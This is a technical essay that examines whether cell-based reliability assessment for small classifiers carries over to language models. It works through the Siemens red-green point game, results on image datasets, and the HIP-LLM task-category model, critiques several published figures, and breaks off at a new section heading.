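# Can cell-based reliability assessment be extended from small classifiers to foundation models?

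## How a failure rate is assembled from small regions of the input space

Software reliability assessment estimates how often a program will fail in use. For a program that handles one request at a time, engineers usually express this as the probability that the next request ends in failure. Safety engineers need this number to compare the program with a benchmark, such as the record of human operators doing the same job. Cell-based assessment is one way to estimate the probability for a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, or cells, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and adds up these error rates, weighting each by the cell's share of actual use.

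Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed the method. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it and spelled out its assumptions. Their main worked example has two numbers as input and two classes as output. By contrast, foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Their inputs include text of any length, and many of their tasks have no fixed list of correct answers. Researchers have since defined a failure probability for language models, using categories of task instead of cells. How much of the original calculation can be reused depends on what each step requires, which is easy to see in the small example.

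### A game with red and green points

The example comes from a student competition that Siemens ran in 2021. An assessor picks a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square. He draws n points from the distribution and colours each one red if it falls inside S and green if outside. A safety expert, who sees only the coloured points, has to train a classifier on them, state an upper bound on the probability that it gets the next point wrong, and justify that bound. The colours stand for signal lights. Mistaking red for green may cause an accident, while the opposite error only wastes time or money. Siemens suggested that a misclassification probability of one in a thousand or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses, but that safety-critical uses need far lower figures.

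This setup deliberately leaves out many of the difficulties practitioners face. Siemens Mobility lists the simplifications: data is available in any quantity, every label is correct, samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an ideal boundary separates the classes perfectly. The reasoning was that anyone who cannot bound the error under these conditions has little hope of bounding it for a self-driving car.

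A few terms carry the whole subject. A *demand* is one unit of use that can succeed or fail, here a single point. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands in actual use, written Op(x); in the game it is the assessor's distribution, which the safety expert does not know. An *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether an output is a failure, and here it consists of comparing the classifier's output with the true colour. The *failure probability* λ is the probability that the next demand drawn from the profile fails:

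λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. For a classifier this is the misclassification probability per input. It is also the share of failures that a user would see in the long run, over an endless series of independent demands. Note that λ belongs to the model and the profile together. A classifier that errs only near the border between red and green has a high λ for users whose points crowd the border and a λ close to zero for users whose points stay away from it.

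### What direct testing can establish

The obvious way to estimate λ, which needs no cells, is to draw n fresh points from the profile, have the oracle mark the classifier's outputs, and count the failures. If the draws are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives a confidence bound on λ. The 95% upper bound is the largest failure probability that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. For example, 18 failures in 1,000 points give an observed rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of about 2.7%.

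A classifier with failure probability p passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test finds no failures, setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand therefore takes three thousand correctly labelled points without a failure, and a claim of one in a million takes three million such points. A single failure raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7.

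The arithmetic holds only because the test points come from the operational profile, and much neural network testing chooses its points differently. Dong and colleagues distinguish assessment testing, which estimates reliability, from debug testing, which tries to find as many faults as possible; the earlier work they cite for the distinction includes a 1998 paper by Frankl and colleagues. Debug testing targets inputs where the model is likely to fail. Even if it finds five hundred failures, that count does not show how often a user will meet one, since all five hundred may come from inputs no user ever enters. However, a test drawn faithfully from the profile can miss a rare fault that a directed search would find in minutes.

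### Robust, and wrong

Dong and colleagues had a reason for not stopping at direct testing. Machine-learning models are notorious for getting an input right and a nearly identical one wrong, and a test set made of isolated points leaves the surroundings of each point unexamined. *Local robustness* is how far a model's output stays the same for inputs close to a given one. "Close" needs a distance, and theirs is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so that the neighbourhood of a point in two dimensions is a small square. An input in the neighbourhood that the model puts in a different class from the central point is an adversarial example. Formal verification tries to establish whether any adversarial example exists in the neighbourhood. Dong and colleagues prefer to estimate how likely one is, on the ground that every practical application tolerates some risk and that proofs of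 total absence are rarely within reach. For a region η and a label y, their measure is

R(η, y) = the probability that the model outputs y, for an input drawn from the profile within η.

Robustness alone cannot support a claim about reliability. A classifier that outputs "dog" for every input is perfectly robust, since no change to a picture will change the output, but it mislabels every picture of anything else. The remedy is to measure robustness against the region's true label, y, so that a stable wrong answer counts as failure. This measure is called *astuteness*, a term from Yang and colleagues (2020). The dog classifier has an astuteness of 1 in regions that contain dogs and 0 everywhere else.

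Astuteness is what connects robustness to reliability, because one minus the astuteness of a region is simply the failure probability within that region. If m cells cover the whole input space without overlapping, then

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next demand falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure probability inside it. Nothing is approximate about this formula; it is the ordinary rule for combining conditional probabilities. Take just two cells. One receives 90% of use and has an error rate of 0.1%, and the other receives 10% and has an error rate of 5%. The failure probability is 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%, whereas a plain average of the two error rates would give 2.55%. All the difficulty lies in finding the weights and the error rates.

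### The four steps

The assessor starts with the size of the cells. Each cell needs a single true label, because without one nobody can say what counts as an error inside it. Here Dong and colleagues rely on a property that Yang and colleagues observed in common image datasets: examples of different classes keep a minimum distance from each other. In the two-dimensional example they searched for the smallest distance between points of different colours and got 0.004013. They then chose cells with sides of 0.004, just small enough that no two collected points of different colours can share one. This cuts the square into 250 × 250 cells, 62,500 in all. (For images the number of cells explodes, and the method has to settle for a sample of them.)

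The margin is thin, and new data can lower the estimate behind it but never raise it, because the smallest distance between points of different colours in a sample is never below the smallest distance in the whole population. Siemens's game keeps the two colours from overlapping but does not require a gap between them. If the regions touch and people use the area where they touch, the true minimum distance is zero, and some cells straddle the border however small the assessor makes them. Dong and colleagues set the error rate of any cell found to contain both colours to 1, the worst possible value. But their choice of cell size ensures that no cell contains both colours in the data already collected, so this precaution has no effect until new labelled data arrive. A border running straight across the square would pass through at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of the total, which is about as large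 as the overall failure probability the method reports.

Next come the weights. Kernel density estimation turns scattered points into a smooth density by centring a small bump on every point and averaging the bumps. In one dimension the formula is

Op(x) ≈ (1/nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h)

where the Xⱼ are the n collected points, K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. The weight of a cell is the density at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016. Dong and colleagues used a Gaussian bump, and cross-validation (trying several bandwidths and scoring each on data held back from the fit) selected h = 0.2. That is fifty times the side of a cell. Neighbouring cells thus get almost identical weights, and if real usage had any fine structure the estimate would smooth it away. To measure the uncertainty they resampled the data many times, refitted the density each time and recorded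 how much it moved.

This step assumes that the collected data reflect actual use. The setup of Siemens's game guarantees this. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that elsewhere the assumption often fails, because developers like to train on data with every class well represented, regardless of what users will later send. The assessor can reweight the data or add simulated examples to bring them closer to expected use. Estimating the profile requires no labels, which is an advantage because unlabelled records of use usually cost much less than labelled ones.

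To estimate a cell's error rate, the assessor runs the classifier on random inputs from the cell and takes the share of outputs that differ from the cell's true label. Dong and colleagues draw these inputs uniformly, conjecturing that inputs within so small a region differ only by noise, but they accept that a particular application may need another distribution. Finding the true label is harder. If the cell contains a collected point, it takes that point's label. If it contains none, there is no human label to use, so the classifier labels a number of random inputs from the cell and the majority label counts as the truth. This is sound only if the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, which the method has to assume.

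The last step is to add everything up. Both the weights and the error rates are estimates with variances of their own, and if all of them are independent the mean and variance of the total are

E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] )

If the total is treated as roughly normal, its 97.5% upper bound is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify but assume it to keep the mathematics tractable. The weights are the clearest problem because adjacent cells take theirs from the same broad bumps, so an error in one very likely means an error in the next. A formula without covariance terms will therefore tend to make the total look more certain than it is.

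### A bound below the test error

Besides the running example, Dong and colleagues applied the method to two more two-dimensional datasets, one sparse and one dense. For the dense dataset, they halved the side length of the cells to 0.002, which gives 250,000 cells.

| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted cell average | Weighted estimate of λ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.2982% | 0.4891% | 0.4899% |
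| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.8025% | 0.8290% | 0.8319% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.4739% | 0.5249% | 0.5252% |

In the published results, the column headed as the variance of λ seems to be mislabelled. Its value for the running example is 0.000004, and adding 1.96 × 0.000004 to the mean of 0.004891 gives the published bound of 0.004899, so the column must hold standard deviations. The other two rows agree to within rounding. If 0.000004 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the bound about 0.88%.

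By either reading, the upper bound for the running example is below the error that the same classifier showed on its test set, and by the published figures it is lower by a factor of almost four. For the sparse dataset the factor is nearly ten. (None of the three bounds meets Siemens's target of one in a thousand.)

Dong and colleagues argue that the average error over cells is lower than the test error because classifiers trained on such simple data are much more robust than image classifiers. In the running example, the weighted estimate is higher than the unweighted average because the classifier's mistakes cluster along the class border near the middle of the square, where the density of use is also high. In the sparse dataset, usage is nearly uniform, so weighting changes the estimate little. With dense data, all three measures are closer together.

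This convincingly explains why the weighted and unweighted figures differ, but it does much less to explain the gap between the cell-based estimate and the test error. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, then the test error is also an unbiased estimate of λ, the quantity the cells are used to estimate. A robust classifier may well have a low λ, but its test error should then be low too, and the two estimates, if both are good, should agree within their margins of error.

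Chance could account for the difference if the test set was small, but Dong and colleagues do not give its size. A classifier with a true failure probability of 0.49% would make two or more errors in 111 points, an error rate of at least 1.8%, about one time in ten. It would make 18 or more errors in 1,000 points, which is also at least 1.8%, only about four times in a million.

The labelling of empty cells is the other possible source of error, and sampling noise aside, it can only understate the error rate in those cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, every vote goes to the wrong colour, so the method takes that colour as the truth and records an error rate of zero instead of 100%. In general, with two classes and a true error rate of e in an empty cell, the method records e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. Because the cells are tiny, the classifier gives the same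 output across almost all of them, and an empty cell shows a nonzero error rate only if the classifier's boundary runs through it. A boundary misplaced by several cell widths leaves a strip of misclassified points, and the method counts those in empty cells as correct.

The cells that do contain data are unlikely to make up for this. Dong and colleagues describe the collected points as the training set, and the classifier errs on only 0.05% of its training data. Its mistakes on new points must therefore fall mostly where training points were missing, which is where its own predictions are used as the correct labels. Across the three datasets, the gap is widest for sparse data and narrowest for dense data. This fits the explanation, but three datasets that differ in several ways cannot prove it. Dong and colleagues do not report how many cells are empty, so the size of the effect is unknown.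 They warn that the vote rests on a strong assumption if the input space contains "failure regions" where the model does worse than random labelling, and they propose finding such regions by other means or paying people to label them. The check is easier in Siemens's game, because the assessor knows the region S and could label every empty cell correctly and run the sum again.

In a later comparison, Dong and colleagues also assessed CORONET, a decision tree that uses eleven inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimate matched one from 100,000 plain random samples, which is good evidence that the sampling and summing work. The match would be evidence about the labels only if someone knew the true outcome for each sampled input, and the account of the experiment mentions no source for those outcomes.

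The margin of the published bound, 0.0008 percentage points, calls for the same caution because it covers only the noise in the density estimate and the noise from sampling inside cells. Running the classifier on more random inputs reduces the sampling noise and takes little computation, but it adds no information about which colour is correct. Errors in the labels of the empty cells do not enter the variance, so the 97.5% confidence level holds only if the assumptions do. With direct testing, about 750 labelled points drawn from the profile, with no failures among them, would support the same upper bound of 0.49% at the same confidence level without any assumption about cells.

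## The first extension, to images, and what changes with text

A computer can easily divide the unit square into 62,500 cells, but dividing the space of even very small photographs is impossible. The method therefore had to change before anyone thought of applying it to a language model.

Dong and colleagues tested it on two standard image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. To a classifier, an MNIST image is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, or a point in 784-dimensional space. With a cell size of 0.300, four cells cover the range of one pixel, so a full partition has about 4⁷⁸⁴ cells, or roughly 10⁴⁷². This reads 0.300 as the side of a cell, as in the two-dimensional examples. If it is the distance from the centre to a face, two cells cover the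 range and the count drops to 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the cell size was 0.100, which gives 10³⁰⁷² cells if that is also the side length.

Faster computers would not help, because the collected images occupy at most 70,000 of the MNIST cells, and nearly all the others contain only pictures that look like static. An assessor who drew cells at random from the full partition would almost never draw one that contains a digit.

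The cell size again depends on the distance between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured how far each image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other collections lies from the nearest image with a different label. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, they found the classes far enough apart for the perturbations that robustness researchers commonly use. They add that pictures of dogs that look like cats may well exist, but mostly do not occur in collections this clean. Images from a robot's camera are not selected in this way, so their classes may be closer together.

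### Regions around known images

An image's label depends far more on features, such as the stroke of a 7, than on single pixels. A variational autoencoder uses this fact by pairing two neural networks, an encoder that compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers back into an image. Dong and colleagues used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation becomes feasible again with so few dimensions, and the density at each compressed image is used as that image's weight.

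Compression makes the profile easier to estimate, but it leaves the number of cells to check as large as before, because robustness concerns changes to the actual pixels. The assessor therefore gives up on covering the space. The decoder turns each compressed point into a clean image, and small perturbations of that image make up a region in pixel space. From these n regions the assessor draws k at random, with replacement, estimates the error rate λᵢ in each, and takes a weighted average:

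λ ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V[λ] ≈ (1/(k − 1)) × ( Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − λ² )

where wᵢ is the weight of region i and the sums run over the k sampled regions. One old difficulty disappears, since every region now surrounds an image with a known label and the classifier no longer has to vote on the correct answer for empty cells. In exchange, the estimate leaves out everything between the regions.

The 2021 version, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, instead divided the compressed space into cells, ranked them by use and checked only the most used ones. It also suggested that, if the checked cells hold 99% of use, the failure probability can be bounded by assuming that the others always fail. This is safe but adds one percentage point to the failure probability, ten times the total that Siemens's target of one in a thousand allows.

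### Errors too rare to find by plain sampling

If a classifier misclassifies one perturbed image in a billion, a million random samples from the region will almost certainly show no error. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) modifies an older technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, for this problem. The technique needs a score for how close an input is to failure. For a classifier, this can be the model's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one. The difference is negative while the model is right and reaches zero at the point of error.

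The algorithm draws, say, 10,000 random images from the region and keeps the tenth that lie closest to failure. It copies these until it has 10,000 again and moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or falls below the level already reached. It then keeps the closest tenth again and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the estimated probability. An error rate of one in a million takes six rounds, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. If the region contained no errors, the rounds would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

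They tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, for which formal verification can settle whether a counterexample exists. Of 500 properties, 172 had one. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

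The smallest estimates can't be checked this way. Dong and colleagues report an error rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the region around one MNIST image, which no amount of plain sampling could confirm. The exact figure hardly matters for λ, because that average depends on the regions where the classifier does badly. If λ is one in a thousand, it makes no visible difference whether a good region has an error rate of 10⁻¹⁹ or 10⁻⁷. The extra precision matters only when the target for λ is extremely low.

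### What the image experiments found

Dong and colleagues assessed two models per collection, one trained normally and one trained on images perturbed to mislead it (adversarial training). Checking one region took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. Checking the regions in the table one after another would take about eight hours for each MNIST model and two days for each CIFAR-10 model.

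| Model | Region size | Training error | Test error | Regions sampled | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.300 | 0.51% | 2.35% | 70,000 | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.300 | 1.73% | 2.12% | 70,000 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.100 | 1.90% | 8.54% | 25,000 | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.100 | 0.13% | 16.28% | 25,000 | 9.7% |

They also plotted the estimates against k. The unweighted average error over regions settles above the test error for the normally trained models and below it for the adversarially trained ones. For CIFAR-10, the weighted and unweighted curves are close together because the estimated profile is nearly flat. For the normally trained MNIST model, the weighted curve is far lower than the unweighted one, and its variance fluctuates as more regions are added.

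I would not trust the MNIST estimates.

The normally trained classifier misclassifies 2.35% of test images, but its estimated failure probability is fifty times lower. Part of the gap very likely comes from counting the operational profile twice. If the collected images come from that profile, as the method assumes, common kinds of image already account for more of the n regions, so a random draw picks them in proportion to how often they occur in use. Weighting each draw by its density then counts that frequency a second time.

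In the earlier example, two cells receive 90% and 10% of use and have error rates of 0.1% and 5%. Of 100 collected images, 90 lie in the busy cell and have a weight of 0.9 each, and 10 lie in the other and have a weight of 0.1 each. The weighted average is 0.16%, but the true failure probability is 0.59%, the same as the plain average over the 100 images. By this argument, the unweighted curves are the better estimates of λ. Double counting does little harm when the profile is nearly flat, as it is for CIFAR-10.

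The CIFAR-10 figures have other problems. A robust model that misreads an image will usually misread the region around it too, so an estimate of 9.7% is hard to reconcile with a test error of 16.28%. Many of the sampled regions probably surround training images, on which the model's error is only 0.13%. Dong and colleagues do not report separate results for training and test images, but the 70,000 regions for MNIST match the size of the whole dataset, including training images. The 31.5% for the normally trained model depends on the assumption that inputs are spread uniformly within a region. That amounts to adding independent random noise to every pixel, whereas real cameras mostly produce blur and changes of light.

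The result also depends heavily on how the assessor constructs the regions. For an MNIST classifier with the same training and test errors, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* reports 3.65%, 77 times the later figure, using cells in compressed space.

The upper bounds also assume that the only uncertainty that matters comes from drawing k regions out of n. The formula omits the variances of the weights and of the error rates, which the two-dimensional version included. Dong and colleagues defend this for cases where both estimators are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than n. In the MNIST run, k equals the size of the collection. Drawing more regions reduces the sampling error but not any error in the density estimate, so the bound gets tighter as the assumption gets worse. The formula also divides by k − 1 as if all regions counted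 equally. If 1% of the 70,000 regions carried nearly all the weight, the effective sample size would be about 700.

### What text takes away

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. That is far fewer than the number of MNIST cells, which prompts outnumber only once they reach 95 tokens. The input space was already unmanageably large for images, but sampling was workable because there was a useful distance, a continuous region around each image, a short list of labels and a fairly steady pattern of use, none of which text has.

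Distance is harder to define for text. "Which of these medicines may a child take?" and "Which of these medicines may a child not take?" differ by one word and have opposite answers. If distance means the number of changed words, prompts with different answers can be as close as any two prompts can be. A cell guaranteed to have a single correct answer can then hold only one prompt, so partitioning achieves nothing. Two requests for the same thing may also have no words in common. Embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other, seem a natural substitute for the autoencoder's compressed space, but Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that closeness between embeddings does not establish that two inputs make the same demand. A set of rewordings could replace the neighbourhood, provided someone checks that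 they all ask for the same thing.

The loss of continuity also affects sampling. A picture of a 7 is still a picture of a 7 after one pixel gets slightly brighter, but tokens can only be swapped whole, and random swaps mostly produce nonsense or a different question. Multilevel splitting therefore can't move in small steps. It usually lacks a usable score too, because an oracle that marks answers only as right or wrong doesn't measure how close they came to failure. A grader could provide a finer score, but each step would then require generating and grading a new answer. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that splitting gives unbiased estimates, but that proof assumes the score has a continuous distribution.

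For a classifier of ten digits, the oracle only has to compare two labels, and one human label applies to a whole region. A request to summarise a contract has many good answers, and two of them may have no sentence in common, so they can't be checked against a stored label or by majority vote. People or other models have to judge each answer. Zhao notes that human raters disagree and that model judges can favour answers for their position, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own output. He also cites work by Zhou and colleagues on the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, in which instruction-adapted models were more often correct but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of these errors. An oracle that misses plausible errors makes the model look more reliable than it is, and adding test questions will not correct this.

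Finally, density estimation needs many records from one distribution. A classifier's use can change over time, and Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile from live data. But a road-sign classifier does one task, while a general assistant may get code, letters and medical questions in proportions that change as people find new uses for it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) criticises fixed benchmarks for neglecting such changes. Zhao says the profile of a language-model service must also include languages, conversation histories and retrieved documents, any of which can change during the assessment.

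### What remains of the formula

The weighted sum λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ still holds, since it requires only that the groups do not overlap and together cover every input. For discrete inputs such as text, the integral that defines λ becomes a sum. One could sort all prompts by whether they contain the word "not", and the formula would still be exact.

The original method needed small cells with a single true label so that one human label could be used to mark thousands of perturbed inputs. If an oracle can judge every answer separately, the groups of inputs can be as broad and varied as the assessor likes. But the error rate in a broad group depends on which inputs users send. Suppose a model fails on 2% of short programming tasks and 20% of long ones. For users whose programming tasks are 90% short, the failure probability is 3.8%, and for users who send equal numbers of both it is 11%. A test set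 with the first mix will underestimate the failure probability for the second set of users, even if the assessor knows precisely how much of their use is programming.

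## Task categories in place of cells: the HIP-LLM model

Sorting prompts by task is an obvious way to form broad groups, because most test sets already cover a single kind of task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built their reliability model, HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability), on such *task categories*, for example Python problems or questions about a short text. *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* published it in 2026. Zhao, a co-author, credits it with the first formal definition of reliability for language models in the software engineering tradition.

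### The chance of a run without failure

Cell-based assessment estimates λ, the probability that the next demand fails. HIP-LLM's definition of reliability looks further ahead, to the probability that none of the next n demands fails. If users draw their demands independently from a profile π, then

R(n, π) = (1 − λ)ⁿ

and λ is simply 1 − R(1, π). The standard definition of software reliability refers to operation without failure for a stated period, and for a system that answers requests, the number of requests is a sensible measure of time. Long runs are demanding. A 90% chance of ten successes in a row requires a failure probability of about 1%, and the same chance over a hundred tasks requires about one in a thousand, the figure Siemens suggested for some safety-related uses.

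One demand may consist of several closely related questions that serve a single goal. The formula holds only if the outcome of one demand does not affect the next, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit the model to tasks that each start in a fresh session. Long conversations and agents with memory need other models, which a later section covers.

### From test results to one number

HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a tree. The whole model is at the top, broad domains such as coding come below it, and each domain splits into subdomains, which are the task categories. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) had already used similar nested structures to analyse evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute.

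Each subdomain j in domain i has an unknown success probability θᵢⱼ. The number of test tasks the model gets right, Cᵢⱼ out of Nᵢⱼ, follows a binomial distribution. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for θᵢⱼ and updates it with the test results. A Beta(α, β) prior makes this easy because, after C successes and N − C failures, the updated distribution is Beta(α + C, β + N − C). α and β act like counts of imaginary successes and failures from before the test.

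The subdomains of one domain share a prior with two parameters of their own:

θᵢⱼ ~ Beta(μᵢνᵢ, (1 − μᵢ)νᵢ)

Here μ is the success rate to expect across the domain and ν measures how closely the subdomains cluster around it. Both are unknown, and all the results in the domain help to estimate them. For given values of μ and ν, the expected success rate of a subdomain is

(Cᵢⱼ + μᵢνᵢ) / (Nᵢⱼ + νᵢ)

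Suppose μ is 60% and ν is 50. A subdomain with 8 correct answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 63%, close to μ, while one with 800 out of 1,000 gets 79%, close to its own score of 80%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It stabilises estimates for subdomains with few tests, but can misjudge a subdomain that differs from the others.

The usage weights come in last. If Ωᵢⱼ is the share of subdomain j within its domain and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all use, then

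pᵢ = Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ and p_L = Σ Wᵢ pᵢ

which is the weighted sum of the cell-based method, carried out in two stages and with success in place of failure. An assessor who is unsure of the weights can enter them as probability distributions.

Finally, p_L is uncertain too, so HIP-LLM gives a distribution for R(n, π). Someone who quotes only the mean of this distribution can get a better figure by testing less. Suppose the prior is uniform, Beta(1, 1), and a model solves 8 of 10 test tasks. The success rate then has a mean of 75%, but the expected chance of ten further successes is 12.4%, more than twice 0.75¹⁰, because most of that chance comes from the possibility that the true success rate is well above 75%. If the model instead solves 800 of 1,000 tasks, the mean success rate rises to 80%, while the expected chance of ten successes falls to 10.8%. A low percentile avoids this problem. In the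 same example, the fifth percentile for the chance of ten successes rises from about 0.2% to 8%.

### Priors as intervals

The shared parameters μ and ν also need priors. HIP-LLM uses μ ~ Beta(a, b) and a gamma distribution for ν with shape c and rate d, so the prior mean of ν is c/d. Experts can rarely defend an exact value for each of these four numbers. *Imprecise probability* lets them give intervals instead. The assessor repeats the calculation across all the priors the intervals allow, and the lowest and highest results form an envelope.

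Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses and a Beta prior whose two parameters may each lie anywhere between 1 and 3. They give the range of the posterior mean as 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow, because parameters of 1 and 3 give 4/14, or 0.29, and 3 and 1 give 6/14, or 0.43. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors would give 0.300 to 0.302, so imprecision of this size matters only when data are scarce.

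Their recipe for turning an expert's opinion into intervals has the same problem. The expert believes that reliability in a domain lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and they translate this into intervals of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. But a = 8 and b = 4 give a prior mean of 0.67, well below the expert's range. The recipe also sets ν from the expert's confidence, expressed as 30 to 100 observations. An expert can be very sure of a domain's average and still expect its subdomains to differ widely, which calls for large values of a and b with a small ν.

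In the experiments, a and b ranged from 1 to 12 and c and d from 1 to 25. Changing a or b mostly moved the envelope sideways, and changing c or d mostly widened or narrowed it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues computed each envelope from 160 sampled combinations per domain. A sample can miss the extreme combinations, so the true envelope is at least as wide as the one they plot.

### Four benchmarks and four models

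HIP-LLM was tested on four public benchmarks in two domains. The coding domain consists of MBPP, which has basic Python problems, and DS-1000, which has data-science problems in Python. The domain the paper calls reasoning consists of BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. Each language model had one attempt per task, in a fresh session.

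| Benchmark | Share of assumed use | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 | 11.9% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ | 41.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H | 44.0% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 79.8% | 68.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Each share is the product of the published weights at the two levels, and the last row applies the shares to the accuracies. All four models have since been superseded, so the figures are useful mainly as an illustration.

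Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the shares in proportion to dataset size instead of measuring them, and they state that such weights are unsuitable for a real deployment. The total of 81.2% therefore describes a hypothetical user who spends 44% of the time on high-school reading questions, because RACE-H contains many of them. It also does not cover translation, letters or any other work outside the four benchmarks. If such work made up 30% of someone's use and nobody had tested it, the overall failure probability could be anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide.

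The published description of the results doesn't match the accuracy table. It places Haiku 3.5 last on RACE-H and GPT-4o second, but in the table Haiku 3.5 is first and GPT-4o trails the next model by 27 points. It also puts the chance of success on the next task between 80% and 87% for all four models, with GPT-4o close behind Sonnet 4.5, but the table gives GPT-4o 68% and no model more than 81.2%. With this many tests, the priors can't explain such large differences, so the plots and the table seem to come from different data. GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H also looks suspicious, because a smaller model in the same family scored 82%. An error in extracting the chosen answers could produce such a result, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat it as a real weakness.

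Pooling had little effect here. The smallest benchmark, MBPP, supplied 257 problems, and the priors allow ν to average at most 25. Even if the shared mean were 80%, adding 25 imaginary results at that rate would raise GPT-4o's score on MBPP only from 47.1% to 50%.

### The same accuracies under different usage

The usage weights matter much more. Take GPT-4o's 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H at face value. A user whose reading tasks are 80% BoolQ and 20% RACE-H gets

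0.8 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.552 = 83.8%

and a user with the opposite mix gets 62.3%. The probability of ten successes in a row is 0.838¹⁰, or about 17%, for the first user and 0.623¹⁰, or about 0.9%, for the second. Neither the model nor the test results changed between the two calculations.

For Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same mixes give success rates of 88.8% and 85.2%, or about a 30% and a 20% chance of ten successes in a row. Moving one percentage point of use from one category to another changes the success rate by a hundredth of the difference between their accuracies. The ranking of the models also depends on the mix. GPT-4o scored 0.9 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on BoolQ, so by these figures it is more reliable for users who send fewer than about 3% RACE-H questions, though that difference may well be noise.

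Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied RACE-H's share of reading tasks from 10% to 90% and found the same contrast, with GPT-4o's envelopes moving far apart and Sonnet 4.5's overlapping heavily. GPT-4o was very sensitive to usage even though it is as general as the other models, contrary to the researchers' expectation that general-purpose models would be less sensitive than specialised ones.

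The formula gives little support to the HIP-LLM paper's suggestion that users can choose a model by comparing curves of reliability against n, the number of tasks in a row. The paper suggests a high but steep curve for a few critical medical questions and a lower but flatter one for a long legal review. But if one model has a higher success rate on a single task, it also has a higher probability of completing any number of tasks in a row, because raising both rates to the same power preserves their order. Curves for the same mix of tasks can cross only because of uncertainty about the rates, and in the paper's own results the models kept the same order at every length.

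An average mix can also hide differences between users. Suppose 80% of users send only BoolQ questions and 20% send only RACE-H questions. The overall mix is still 80/20, but the average probability of ten successes is 31%, because it combines 39% for the first group with 0.3% for the second. The earlier 17% applies to a user whose own questions follow the 80/20 mix, so the weights have to match the mix sent by the user the claim is about.

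### What the simulations tested

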